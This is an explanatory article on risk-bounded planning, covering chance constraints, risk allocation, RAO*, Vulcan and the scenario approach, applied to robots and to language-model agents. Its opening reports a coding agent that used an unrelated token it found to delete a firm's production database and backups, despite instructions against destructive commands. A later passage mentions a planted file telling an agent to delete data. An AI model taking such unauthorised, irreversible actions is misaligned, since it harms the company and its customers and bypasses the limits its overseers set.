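# Risk-bounded planning as a model for cautious action in AI agents

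## What it means to bound the risk of a plan

Risk-bounded planning is a way of choosing actions under uncertainty. The planner considers only plans whose probability of breaking a stated constraint is below a chosen limit, and picks the one with the best expected result. Operations researchers developed the idea in the 1950s for an oil company that could not guarantee it would meet demand every winter, and roboticists later used it to plan routes for aircraft, spacecraft and trucks. Since 2025 researchers have applied it to language-model agents, which are language models that use tools to act in an environment, step by step, towards a goal. These agents run code, send messages and spend money, and people cannot always undo the results.

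On 24 April 2026 an agent of this kind deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, described the event a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that engineers use for tests, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the hosting company, Railway, a command to delete a storage volume that held both the live data and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms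 had no record of who they were.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored all the data two days after the deletion, within 30 minutes of its chief executive's contact with Crane. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company could do this because it keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. Railway's dashboard already delayed every deletion by 48 hours, but the API the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Crane writes that every Railway token has full permissions, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed and that the creation page did not make the choice obvious.

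When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. A model generates such an explanation after the fact, so it is poor evidence of what produced the command, but the alternatives it lists are the right ones. The agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. But neither Crane nor Railway describes a person or program estimating the chance that the command would affect live data, or comparing that chance with a limit.

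### An agent that must free storage space

In a simpler case, an engineer tells a language-model agent to free space on a server whose disk is nearly full. The largest folder holds old, unlabeled files. The agent can delete them now, archive them by copying them to cheaper storage and then deleting the originals, or ask the folder's owner and wait.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as which files are on the disk, which programs read them and whether another copy exists. The agent sees only part of it. A folder of forgotten test output and a folder that the payroll program opens once a quarter can look identical in a directory listing. An *action* is a command or message that the agent issues, and it changes the state, partly by chance. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its next action based on what it has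 seen. A language-model agent's policy isn't written down anywhere, but results from the model, the instructions and the random sampling of the model's output, so the same agent may archive the folder one day and delete an identical one the next. An *episode* is one complete run on one task. *ProbGuard* (2025), which presents a method for monitoring language-model agents, similarly describes them as systems that move from state to state with some randomness and produce a trajectory of states and actions.

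A *constraint* specifies which states must not occur. For the storage agent, it might be "no file that someone needs is lost". *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018), a planning method for vehicles such as underwater explorers, divides all states into safe states and failure states and treats the mission as over once the vehicle enters a failure state.

A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that its task did not require, and it is harmful if the people affected would object. Emptying the disk is the task. Slower access to the archived files is a side effect that few people would mind, but losing the only payroll records is a harmful one. A plan can satisfy its constraint and still have a harmful side effect. For example, if the agent archives confidential files where outsiders can read them, it has kept the constraint because nothing was lost, but the owner will still object.

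Suppose the three options have the following rewards and risks, which are invented numbers. Archiving carries some risk because a copy can be corrupt, and asking also carries some because owners can be wrong about their own files.

| Action | Reward | Probability that a needed file is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | 4% |
| Archive first | 8 | 0.5% |
| Ask the owner | 5 | 0.1% |

### What a stated probability has to mean

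The figures in the right-hand column are useful only if they match what happens. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose that over a year an agent estimates a 4% chance of loss for each of 1,000 deletions. If about 40 of them lose a needed file, the estimates are calibrated. If 120 do, the true rate is 12%, and an engineer who accepted risks of up to 5% has been exposed to more than twice that limit while the agent's reports showed 4%.

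A calibrated estimate can still be uninformative. An agent could assign a 4% risk to each of the 1,000 deletions, see 40 go wrong, and be calibrated without distinguishing the bad deletions from the good. Suppose a better estimator assigns 1% to 900 of the same deletions, of which 9 go wrong, and 31% to the other 100, of which 31 go wrong. It is also calibrated. A limit of 1% per deletion would block all 1,000 under the first set of estimates but allow 900 under the second. Much of a risk estimate's practical value comes from *discrimination*, the ability to rank cases that go wrong above cases that do not.

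Calibration also does not keep an agent within a limit. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), which limits the probability of false statements in a model's output, includes a case where a perfectly calibrated model violates every limit below 10%. Reporting a 10% error rate accurately does not reduce it, so something still has to act on the estimate to meet a lower limit.

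### Never, rarely, or little on average

The engineer could demand that the agent *never* lose a needed file. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalizes this kind of demand as a requirement that the total safety cost of an episode stay at or below a threshold with probability 1. With a threshold of zero, no row of the table meets this requirement. Leaving the disk alone may not meet it either, since a full disk can stop a database from saving new records.

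Physical systems have the same difficulty. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) considers a small automated aircraft that must avoid a storm. The shortest route passes close to the storm's edge. A wider margin lowers the risk and lengthens the trip, but no margin removes the risk entirely, because there is always some chance of a large enough gust. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) finds the same for self-driving trucks among other traffic, and softens the problem by counting a stopped truck as safe even if another vehicle then hits it. One could likewise count only the losses that the storage agent's own actions cause. Inaction would then always comply with "never", but it might be the only policy that did, and it would leave the disk full.

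A *chance constraint* is less strict. It requires the probability of a stated violation to be at most the *risk budget*, a number the engineer chooses. The best action in the table is to delete with a budget of 5%, to archive with 1%, and to ask with 0.2%.

Ono and colleagues argue that replacing the limit with a penalty, however large, guarantees no particular bound on the probability of violation. The options in the table illustrate this. Suppose the agent subtracts a penalty of 100 for each lost file. Deleting scores 10 − 4 = 6 and archiving scores 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so the agent archives. If storage becomes scarce and all the rewards double, deleting scores 20 − 4 = 16 and archiving scores 16 − 0.5 = 15.5, so the agent deletes. Its risk has risen from 0.5% to 4%, although nobody decided to accept more risk. A 1% chance constraint would have ruled out deletion both before and after the rewards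 doubled.

The remaining option is an *expected-cost constraint*, a limit on average harm. It can rank actions differently from a chance constraint. Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete two folders. One holds cached images, and there is a 4% chance that someone needs them, in which case rebuilding them would cost $50. The other holds database copies, and there is a 0.5% chance that they are the only ones, in which case deleting them would cost $200,000. The average harm is $2 for the images and $1,000 for the database copies. A $100 cap on average harm permits deleting the images but not the database copies. A 1% limit on the probability of loss does the reverse, which is hard to defend unless the constraint counts only serious losses.

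Limiting only the average damage also has a weakness, which *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows with a toy problem. At each step an agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends both. If damage may never exceed five units, the best policy goes left exactly five times in every episode. If damage may only *average* five units, the best policy goes left with probability five-sixths at each step. Both policies average five units of damage, but under the second, a sixth of episodes have no damage and about 13% have more than ten units. The strict limit works well here because the agent, unlike the storage agent, controls exactly how much damage it does.

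A limit on expected cost can guarantee a strict bound on the probability of violation if the costs are suitably defined, although Ono and colleagues argue that such limits cannot. Ayton and Williams point out that if entering a failure state costs 1, everything else costs 0, and failure ends the episode, then the expected cost equals the probability of failure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the connection to episodes that continue after a violation. It assigns a cost of 1 to each step in an unsafe state, subtracts an allowance equal to the risk budget over the whole episode, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most the budget. Since every episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, the probability of violation is also at most the budget.

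A policy can satisfy a chance constraint and still exceed the corresponding limit on the average number of unsafe steps. Suppose the risk budget is 1%, so the limit is an average of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode. An agent that enters an unsafe state in 0.5% of episodes and stays there for ten steps each time averages 0.05 unsafe steps, five times the limit, though its probability of violation is only half the budget. An expected-cost constraint can therefore enforce a chance constraint if someone designs the cost for that purpose, but it will also rule out some policies that the chance constraint would allow.

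### The general formula and its origin

Write $\pi$ for the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the state and action at step $t$, $R$ for the reward, $n$ for the number of steps and $\Delta$ for the risk budget. The planning problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\text{some state among } s_1,\dots,s_n \text{ is a failure state}\right]\le\Delta .$$

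The planner maximises expected reward while keeping the probability of violating a constraint at or below $\Delta$. This probability is the *execution risk* at the start of the episode. More generally, execution risk is the probability that a constraint is violated at some point between now and the end of the plan. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams derived it in *RAO* for agents that see only part of the state.

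The formula can favor a random policy, which people may not expect. With a budget of 1%, the storage agent does best by deleting with probability one-seventh and archiving otherwise. This uses up the 1% exactly and raises the expected reward from 8, for always archiving, to about 8.3. The agent takes an action with a 4% risk in one episode out of seven, and the constraint still holds. Ayton and Williams consider only policies without such randomness, partly because people find them easier to interpret and repeat.

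The idea came from work on scheduling heating oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds published in 1958 as *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. A year later, Charnes and Cooper gave the method its general form and its name in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. According to *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, a 1972 retrospective by Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, the team first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game. They gave this up because the solution depended on treating the weather as if it had foresight and malice. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some possible winters would have made that impossible, and the company had already fallen short several times. So the team wanted a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

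Their formula was $\mathbb{P}[g(x(b),b)\ge 0]\ge\alpha$. Here $b$ stands for the uncertain quantities, such as demand, and $x(b)$ is a decision rule, or policy, that can respond to what the planner has observed. The condition $g\ge 0$ holds when, for example, supply covers demand, and $\alpha$ is the required reliability, or $1-\Delta$. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) call such constraints a compromise, adopted because satisfying a condition in every possible case can be too costly or impossible. They add that the formula requires a known probability distribution, which is not always easy to obtain in practice.

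*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of planning with learned models, states that chance constraints require credible probabilities. This condition is hard to meet for language-model agents. The oil planners could represent the weather by a probability distribution, but nobody has a comparable distribution for what an unlabelled folder contains, or for what a language model will do with it.

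### Where the approaches part

Researchers and developers have responded in four main ways. Some build a probability model of the agent and its surroundings and use it to compute the risk. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), for example, computes an upper bound on the probability that a run enters an unsafe state. Others place a *gate* outside the agent that either lets a proposed action run or stops it and hands over control, and they calibrate the gate's threshold on past cases with known outcomes. Others start from a *reference policy*, an existing policy whose risk is known or assumed to be acceptable, and limit how far the agent may depart from it. Many developers set no numerical bound and rely on training, narrow permissions and measures that make actions reversible, such as Railway's 48-hour delay.

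Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent can estimate its own risk. If the storage agent's 4% estimate is reliable, a planner or a gate can use it directly. If not, the estimate has to come from somewhere else, or the safeguard has to work without one. Another dispute is about how to get from limits on single actions to limits on whole tasks, because an agent that keeps the risk of each deletion within 1% may make hundreds of deletions in an episode. A third is about whether a guarantee still holds when conditions change or someone attacks the system. For example, a limit that held on last year's folders may not hold after the company reorganises its servers, or after someone plants a file whose text instructs the agent to delete the rest.

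## Planning under a limit on the probability of failure

When a planner uses an explicit probability model, the people responsible for the outcome choose the risk budget. Space agencies have long worked with such limits, partly by hand. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, describe how ground operators decided whether to correct the course of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity before atmospheric entry. They compared the estimated probability of a safe landing with a threshold, which was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Operators cannot make such decisions during the landing itself. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, the descent took 7 minutes and a radio signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so the spacecraft had to act alone.

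Supporters of this approach want the people responsible for a failure to set the limit in terms they understand. Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019) argue in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* that a required probability of success lets an operator or policymaker choose how cautious a self-driving car should be and see what they give up for that caution. If no route meets the limit, the planner can identify which parts of the trip cause the risk, and the passenger can change the goal.

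Even a carefully tuned penalty for failure doesn't give the operator this control. Ayton and Williams construct a one-step problem with three actions where no penalty selects the best permissible action. With a penalty below 125, the planner takes an action that exceeds the limit, and with a penalty above 125, it takes the safest action. The storage agent would have the same problem if archiving were worth 5.4 instead of 8. Archiving would then score higher than asking the owner only if the penalty for a lost file were below 100, and higher than deleting only if the penalty were above 131. No penalty meets both conditions, so the agent would never archive, although it would with a 1% risk budget.

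### Limits on one step and on the whole plan

A *single* chance constraint limits the probability of a violation at one step, while a *joint* chance constraint limits the probability of any violation during the whole plan, which is usually what the operator cares about. If each step of a ten-step plan has an independent 5% chance of failure, every step meets a single constraint of 5%, but the plan fails with probability $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

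Joint constraints are hard to compute exactly because failures at different steps can overlap. Planners often avoid the problem with the *union bound*, also known as Boole's inequality. Let $F_t$ be the event that the plan violates the constraint at step $t$. For two steps,

$$\mathbb{P}[F_1\text{ or }F_2]=\mathbb{P}[F_1]+\mathbb{P}[F_2]-\mathbb{P}[F_1\text{ and }F_2]\le\mathbb{P}[F_1]+\mathbb{P}[F_2].$$

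By induction, the probability of at least one failure over any number of steps is at most the sum of the probabilities of failure at each step. So the planner can divide the budget $\Delta$ into shares $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ that add up to at most $\Delta$, and require $\mathbb{P}[F_t]\le\delta_t$ at each step. The joint constraint then holds whether or not the failures are independent. The same reasoning applies to failures at different places. *Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path with Application to Risk-Aware Intelligent Intersection* (2022) adds up the risks at the points where vehicles' paths meet.

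The usual objection is that the sum can overstate the risk, so the planner may reject a higher-reward plan whose true risk is within the limit. If ten failures are independent and each has a probability of 0.5%, the sum is 5% and the true probability of at least one failure is 4.89%. Ono, Pavone and colleagues note that for independent failures the gap is of the order of $\Delta^2$, which is small when the budget is small. The gap can be much larger when failures have a common cause. If the storage agent has confused two servers, all ten of its deletions may go wrong together. The true risk could then be as low as 0.5%, a tenth of the sum.

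### Spending the budget where it helps most

The shares need not be equal. Suppose a rover drives past ten rocks, and its position error at each has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The risk permitted at a rock determines how far the planned path must stay from it. With a total limit of $\Delta=0.05$, the planner could give each rock a share of 0.005, or it could give 0.04 to the rock where the rover has the least room to pass and split the remaining 0.01 among the other nine.

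| Division of the budget | Margin at the tightest rock | Margin at each other rock |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of 0.005 | 2.58 standard deviations (26 cm) | 2.58 standard deviations (26 cm) |
| 0.04 for the tightest, about 0.0011 for each other | 1.75 standard deviations (18 cm) | 3.06 standard deviations (31 cm) |

If the tightest rock leaves room for a margin of only 20 cm, the rover has to find another route with equal shares of the risk but can go through with unequal shares. The total risk is within 5% either way.

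The rover's tightest margin shrinks by 0.83 standard deviations, while the other nine grow by 0.48 each, or 4.3 in total. The exchange is worthwhile if a centimeter of margin at the tightest rock worsens the route more than about five times as much as a centimeter elsewhere. This is often true, because extra margin on open ground worsens the route almost not at all.

This is called *risk allocation*, and Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams published an algorithm for it, iterative risk allocation, in 2008. It starts with a fixed division of the budget and finds the best path. Where the path stays farther from an obstacle than that step's share of the risk requires, the algorithm moves some of the unused risk to steps where the safety margin makes the path longer, then plans again. Their later work with Lars Blackmore, which includes the aircraft that must avoid a storm, also divides the risk budget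 this way.

### Dynamic programming for spacecraft and rovers

The rover's path in the example is fixed in advance. A policy that reacts to where the rover ends up can do better, because a rover that has drifted away from a rock no longer needs to steer around it. The standard way to compute such policies is *dynamic programming*, which works backward from the last step. For each state, it finds the action that gives the best sum of the immediate result and the expected result of acting optimally afterward. This works for quantities that add up from step to step, such as fuel or distance, but the probability of at least one failure doesn't add up this way.

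Ono, Pavone and colleagues solve this by counting unsafe steps. Let $I_t$ be 1 if the state at step $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. By the union bound, it is enough to keep the expected total of the $I_t$ within $\Delta$. Their algorithm adds a price $\lambda$ for each unsafe step to the ordinary cost $g_t$ and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t g_t+\lambda\sum_t I_t\right].$$

For any given $\lambda$, dynamic programming finds the best policy and the expected number of unsafe steps under that policy. Raising $\lambda$ never increases that number. The algorithm tries different values of $\lambda$ and narrows the range until it finds the lowest value, within a set tolerance, that keeps the policy within the risk limit. This typically takes 10 to 30 rounds.

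The operator sets $\Delta$ and doesn't have to guess the penalty for risk. The algorithm computes the risk that each candidate penalty leads to before it chooses one. It also computes the lowest bound on risk that any policy can achieve. If that bound is above $\Delta$, the algorithm reports that it has no solution instead of returning a policy that breaks the limit.

The team planned 50-step routes around obstacles on a 100-by-100 grid, then simulated each policy 10,000 times to measure how much unnecessary safety margin the method adds.

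| Risk budget | Failures it allows in 10,000 runs | Planner's upper bound on failures | Failures in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 870 | 805 |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 81 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 6 |

All three policies stayed within their budgets and used most of them. The last count is so small that it gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. The modest difference between the planner's bound and the simulated failures comes from the union bound.

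The team also simulated a Mars landing on terrain data from a real site, East Margaritifer, divided into four million one-meter squares. The spacecraft can correct its course three times, by up to 3,000 m, 20 m and 6 m, and each correction has a random error. Landing on a steep slope or a rock counts as a failure. The planner minimizes the distance the rover must drive after landing to visit its scientific targets.

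With a 1% limit on the probability of failure, the best policy aims near a target labeled D, and the expected drive is 637.8 m. With a 0.1% limit, it aims near target E, where there are fewer obstacles, and the expected drive is 644.8 m; with a 0.01% limit, it is 645.5 m. Reducing the permitted risk by a factor of 100 therefore adds less than 8 m to the expected drive, so an operator who saw these figures would have little reason to accept the 1% risk. Much of the method's value is in letting operators make this comparison. With the 0.1% limit, the computation took about three minutes on average over 40 versions of the problem.

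In the middle case, the computed risk was only 0.016%, although the limit was 0.1%. As the penalty for failure rises, the best landing point jumps from D to E, and no penalty produces a risk between the two. The same problem kept the storage agent from archiving under a penalty. The policy respects the limit, but there may be a better one that no penalty would lead the planner to choose.

A third simulation, of a Moon landing, let the planner choose the flight path as well. A slower transfer can bring the lander down at a steeper angle, which makes its landing point less uncertain. With a risk budget of 10%, allowing 100 days for the transfer instead of 10 shortened the expected drive from 676.5 m to 648.5 m.

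These results depend on two conditions. Ono, Pavone and colleagues supplied the probability distribution of the errors, and they assumed that the spacecraft can observe its own state exactly. Engineers can often estimate how much a thruster varies, but it is unclear whether anyone can build a comparable model of a language-model agent. Even many robots cannot observe their own state exactly.

### When the agent cannot see the state

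An agent that cannot see the state can keep a *belief*, which is a probability for each state it might be in. After each action and observation, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule. The model is then a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), and a policy chooses actions based on the belief.

For example, the storage agent starts with a 4% probability that a folder contains files someone needs. It could first read the access log. Suppose the log shows recent use for 90% of needed folders and 10% of the others. If the log shows no recent use, which happens 86.8% of the time, the probability that the folder is needed falls to 0.46%. If it does show recent use, the probability rises to 27%.

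The agent could delete the folder in the first case, which covers most folders, and ask the owner in the second, where the folder is more likely to be needed. Suppose owners overlook one in 40 needed folders, which matches the 0.1% risk of asking in the original example. Deletions then contribute 0.40% to the risk and questions 0.09%, for a total of 0.49%. The policy's expected reward is 9.34. Archiving every folder has a risk of 0.5% and a reward of 8. So if reading the log carries no penalty, the agent gets more reward with slightly less risk.

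The planner has to consider every observation that might follow each action. With three actions and two possible observations, each step multiplies the number of branches by six, so there are about 60 million after ten steps. Most research on this kind of planning is about how to avoid examining them all.

### RAO* and the calculation of execution risk

*RAO\**, the method of Santana and colleagues, searches forward through this tree of beliefs. They tested it on restoring power supplies and on autonomous science agents. Its central calculation finds the execution risk of a policy from a given belief. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, write it out for continuous observations. With a finite set of observations $z$ it becomes

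$$er(b_t)=r(b_t)+\bigl(1-r(b_t)\bigr)\sum_{z}\mathbb{P}[z\mid b_t,a_t,\text{safe at }t]\;er(b_{t+1}^{z}).$$

Here $r(b_t)$ is the probability, according to the belief $b_t$, that the agent is in an unsafe state now. The sum is the average execution risk from the next belief onward, assuming that the agent is safe now. The total risk therefore includes both the chance of failing now and the chance of surviving this step but failing later.

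A two-step plan might have a 2% risk of failure at the first step. If the agent gets through it, it makes one of two equally likely observations, after which the remaining risk is either 1% or 5%. The remaining risk averages 3%, so the execution risk is $0.02+0.98\times0.03=0.0494$. The union bound would give 0.05, because it also counts a second failure in runs that have already failed. The recursion avoids this overcount however strongly the failures depend on each other, provided the model represents that dependence.

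For agents that can observe the state, *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) uses the same recursion to write execution risk as a linear function of variables that describe how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. A standard integer linear programming solver can then search for the best policy.

RAO\* uses risk estimates to *prune* the search, which means discarding a branch without examining everything beyond it. The estimates must never be higher than the true risk. Then, if an estimate exceeds the budget, the true risk does too, and the planner can discard the branch. RAO\* also needs reward estimates that are never too low, so that it doesn't overlook a good branch.

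Suppose the limit on the probability of failure is 5% and the current risk is 2%. The average risk from the next step onward can then be at most $(0.05-0.02)/0.98$, or about 3.06%. Suppose also that an action leads to two equally likely observations, and that the immediate risk after the first is 1%. The risk after the second can then be at most $(0.0306-0.5\times0.01)/0.5$, or about 5.1%. If the immediate risk after the second observation is already 8%, the planner discards the action without examining later steps.

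Passing this test does not prove that an action is acceptable. If the immediate risk after the second observation were 5%, the action would pass, but later steps could still take the total over the budget. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the planner has to check every surviving action again, which complicates the algorithm and slows it down. Their own test needs no second check, but it applies to a different constraint. If RAO\* runs to completion, the full calculation finds any violation the pruning missed, so the objection concerns computing time rather than safety.

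Zhitnikov and Indelman also object to averaging the probability of safety over possible observations. Suppose a policy must be safe with a probability of at least 70%, and three equally likely observations lead to beliefs that give the agent a 10%, 100% and 100% chance of being safe. The average is 70%, so the policy passes, even though the agent has a 90% chance of being unsafe after the first observation. RAO\* partly corrects this by applying the constraint again from each later belief. Zhitnikov and Indelman would instead require each belief along the way to be safe enough, or allow only a stated fraction of future belief sequences to include a belief that isn't safe enough.

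Their rule exposes the bad case, but it doesn't limit the total risk of a long plan. If each of 100 steps is 99.5% safe and failures are independent, the plan fails about 39% of the time. They consider it an advantage that their requirement doesn't get stricter as plans get longer, but an operator who wants to limit the risk of the whole plan needs one that does.

### Stopping the search early

A robot or software agent often has to act before its search has finished, which makes optimistic risk estimates dangerous. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample with a risk limit of 2/3. RAO\* has explored one part of a policy, which reaches a bad state with probability 1/4, and it counts the risk in another, unexplored part as zero. If the search stops then, it returns a policy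 with an estimated risk of 1/4 but a true risk of 3/4, which is over the limit.

The guarantee still holds for a completed search, but the estimate from an interrupted search should not be treated as a bound. One remedy is to do more of the work beforehand. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* introduces iterative RAO\* and prepares a library of maneuvers and an initial policy offline, so that the vehicle can quickly look up sequences of maneuvers as traffic changes.

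Chatterjee and colleagues instead use an algorithm that errs toward overestimating risk. It is a risk-aware version of POMCP, a planner that handles hidden states by simulating many possible futures. The algorithm starts by assuming that the risk is 100%. Each time the simulations find a new history with an acceptable result, it adds that history to a separate tree and lowers its upper bound on the risk. Unexplored branches therefore count as failures. If the search stops early, the planner may be unable to show that any policy meets the limit, but it will not treat an unexplored danger as safe. The constraint requires total reward to reach a threshold with a specified probability, and the method works only if the planner can observe the rewards.

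After the simulations, the algorithm solves a linear program for the probabilities of the possible actions, so the resulting policy can be random. RAO\* returns only deterministic policies, and Chatterjee and colleagues point out that their payoff can be arbitrarily lower than that of the best random policy under the same limit. Allowing random policies can also make planning faster. Ayton and Williams report that an algorithm can find the best random policy in time polynomial in the model's size, while finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They still prefer deterministic policies, partly because random ones are hard to carry out reliably when several agents must coordinate. A language-model agent's randomness can't substitute for a random policy of this kind, because it doesn't come from a calculation about the risk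 budget.

Researchers also disagree about whether RAO\*'s policies are optimal. Santana and colleagues call them optimal deterministic policies, and Chatterjee and colleagues accept this when the search runs to completion. Khonji and colleagues write that RAO\* does not always return an optimal solution and does not bound how far its solution may be from optimal, but they give no example. The policies can certainly be worse than the best randomized ones.

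### Vulcan's Monte Carlo search

Ayton and Williams designed *Vulcan* for problems too large to search in full. A joint limit is difficult to plan under because it applies to all branches of a policy together, so whether an action is acceptable on one branch depends on how much risk the policy takes on all the others. Vulcan replaces this shared limit with a test that it can apply separately to each history (one possible sequence of states and actions).

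Let $r_t$ be the immediate risk at step $t$ of a history without failures, and let $q$ be the product of all the $(1-r_t)$. The *sequence execution risk* of the history is $(1-q)/q$. Histories that end in failure get a value of zero. Dividing by $q$ compensates for those zeros, and Ayton and Williams prove that the average value over all histories equals the policy's execution risk. So if every history has a value of at most $\Delta$, the policy meets the limit.

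This test is stricter than the chance constraint. Suppose a policy has a risk of 2% at the first step and 3% at the second, whatever happens in between. Then $q=0.98\times0.97=0.9506$, and the sequence execution risk is $0.0494/0.9506$, or 5.2%. The execution risk is 4.94%, so the policy meets a limit of 5%, but Vulcan rejects it. With a constant limit, Vulcan also can't take more risk on one branch in exchange for less on another, so it loses some of the benefit of taking risk where it helps most. In return, it can treat each branch separately.

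That separation allows Vulcan to use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples possible futures and favors actions that have earned high rewards or that it has seldom tried. Whenever a sampled history fails the test, Vulcan deletes the last action and samples again. After sampling, it checks the possible immediate outcomes of the chosen policy that the search did not examine.

Ayton and Williams tested the method on a game with three slot machines that have uncertain payouts and a small chance of breaking down, which ends the game. For games of two to eight moves, the policies that pass Vulcan's test earned at most 3.3% less than the best deterministic policy. RAO\* was about twice as fast as Vulcan in games of up to seven moves, but with ten moves it took 3,516 seconds to find the optimum. Vulcan always returned a complete ten-move policy within 310 seconds, and its policies earned 1.2% less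 on average. When Vulcan had less time, some policies were incomplete. The guarantee then covered only the part Vulcan had explored, although it tends to explore the likely outcomes first.

Vulcan also lets the operator specify a curve that gives the highest acceptable risk for each level of expected reward, since mission planners may accept more danger for a more valuable result. In a simulated exploration with about $3.5\times10^{13}$ possible histories, Vulcan found a policy in three minutes. The vehicle went through a narrow gap between obstacles if earlier measurements suggested that the area beyond was valuable, and otherwise turned away.

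### Replacing the distribution with samples

All of these methods need probabilities for what will happen next. The *scenario approach*, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, needs only samples, not a formula for the distribution. The planner draws $N$ independent cases, such as recorded wind conditions, and finds the best plan that satisfies the constraint in every one.

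The required number of samples is easy to calculate for a plan chosen before the samples are drawn. If the plan fails in more than 5% of all cases, its probability of passing $N$ independent tests is below $0.95^N$, which is less than one in a million for 270 tests. But the planner chooses its plan after seeing the samples, so it may find one that works for those samples and few others. Ruling this out requires more samples, and how many depends on how much freedom the planner has in choosing a plan.

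Suppose the planner sets $d$ continuous quantities, and the problem is convex, which means roughly that a mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable and costs no more than the same mixture of their costs. Campi, Simone Garatti and their colleagues showed that it is enough to have

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+d\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the risk budget, and $\beta$ is the probability that unrepresentative samples lead to a plan that exceeds it. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\beta=10^{-6}$ and $d=10$, the formula gives $40\times(13.8+10)$, or 953 samples.

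The set of routes around obstacles is usually not convex, since the average of a path to the left of a rock and a path to the right may run into the rock. If the planner chooses from a finite list of $M$ candidate plans, we can use the union bound instead. The probability that any plan with a risk above $\varepsilon$ passes all $N$ tests is at most $M(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For 1,000 candidates and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$, 405 samples are enough.

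Requiring a plan to succeed in every sample is often stricter than necessary to stay within the risk budget, and one extreme sample can rule out a good plan. In 2010, Blackmore, Ono and colleagues proposed a related method that allows a fraction of the samples to fail, up to the risk budget. This method leaves less of the budget unused, but its estimate of the risk is approximate because the number of samples is finite.

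Small risk budgets also require many samples. With ten continuous quantities and $\beta=10^{-6}$, a budget of 0.01% requires about 476,000 samples, all drawn from the same distribution as the cases in which the plan will be used. A simulator can generate that many gusts of wind, but for the storage agent, someone would have to determine whether anybody needs the files in each sampled folder.

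## Limiting how bad failure can be, not only how often it occurs

Suppose the storage agent has two plans, each with a 1% chance of violating its constraint. If the first plan fails, the agent loses a file that costs $1 to replace, and if the second fails, it loses a database worth $10,000. A chance constraint allows both plans or forbids both, whatever the risk budget, because it limits only the probability of a violation, regardless of the damage. Some researchers therefore think probability is the wrong thing to limit and would rather limit one of several measures that increase with the damage.

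| Measure | File plan | Database plan |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of violation | 1% | 1% |
| Expected cost | $0.01 | $100 |
| Exponential utility (with $\gamma=0.001$) | $0.01 | $5,399 |
| Value at risk at 1% | $0 | $0 |
| Average of the worst 1% (CVaR) | $1 | $10,000 |

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as hitting an obstacle, but object to using them where losses vary in size. Losses vary in this way for an agent that can delete anything from a cache to a company's records.

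### Expected cost and exponential utility

Expected cost is the simplest measure that reflects severity. The standard reference for planning under a limit on it is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) states the problem as

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward of an episode, $J_C$ is its expected total cost and $d$ is the budget. The trouble is that a plan that costs $100 in every episode has the same expected cost as the database plan. An operator can put $100 per episode in the accounts, but may not survive the loss of the database.

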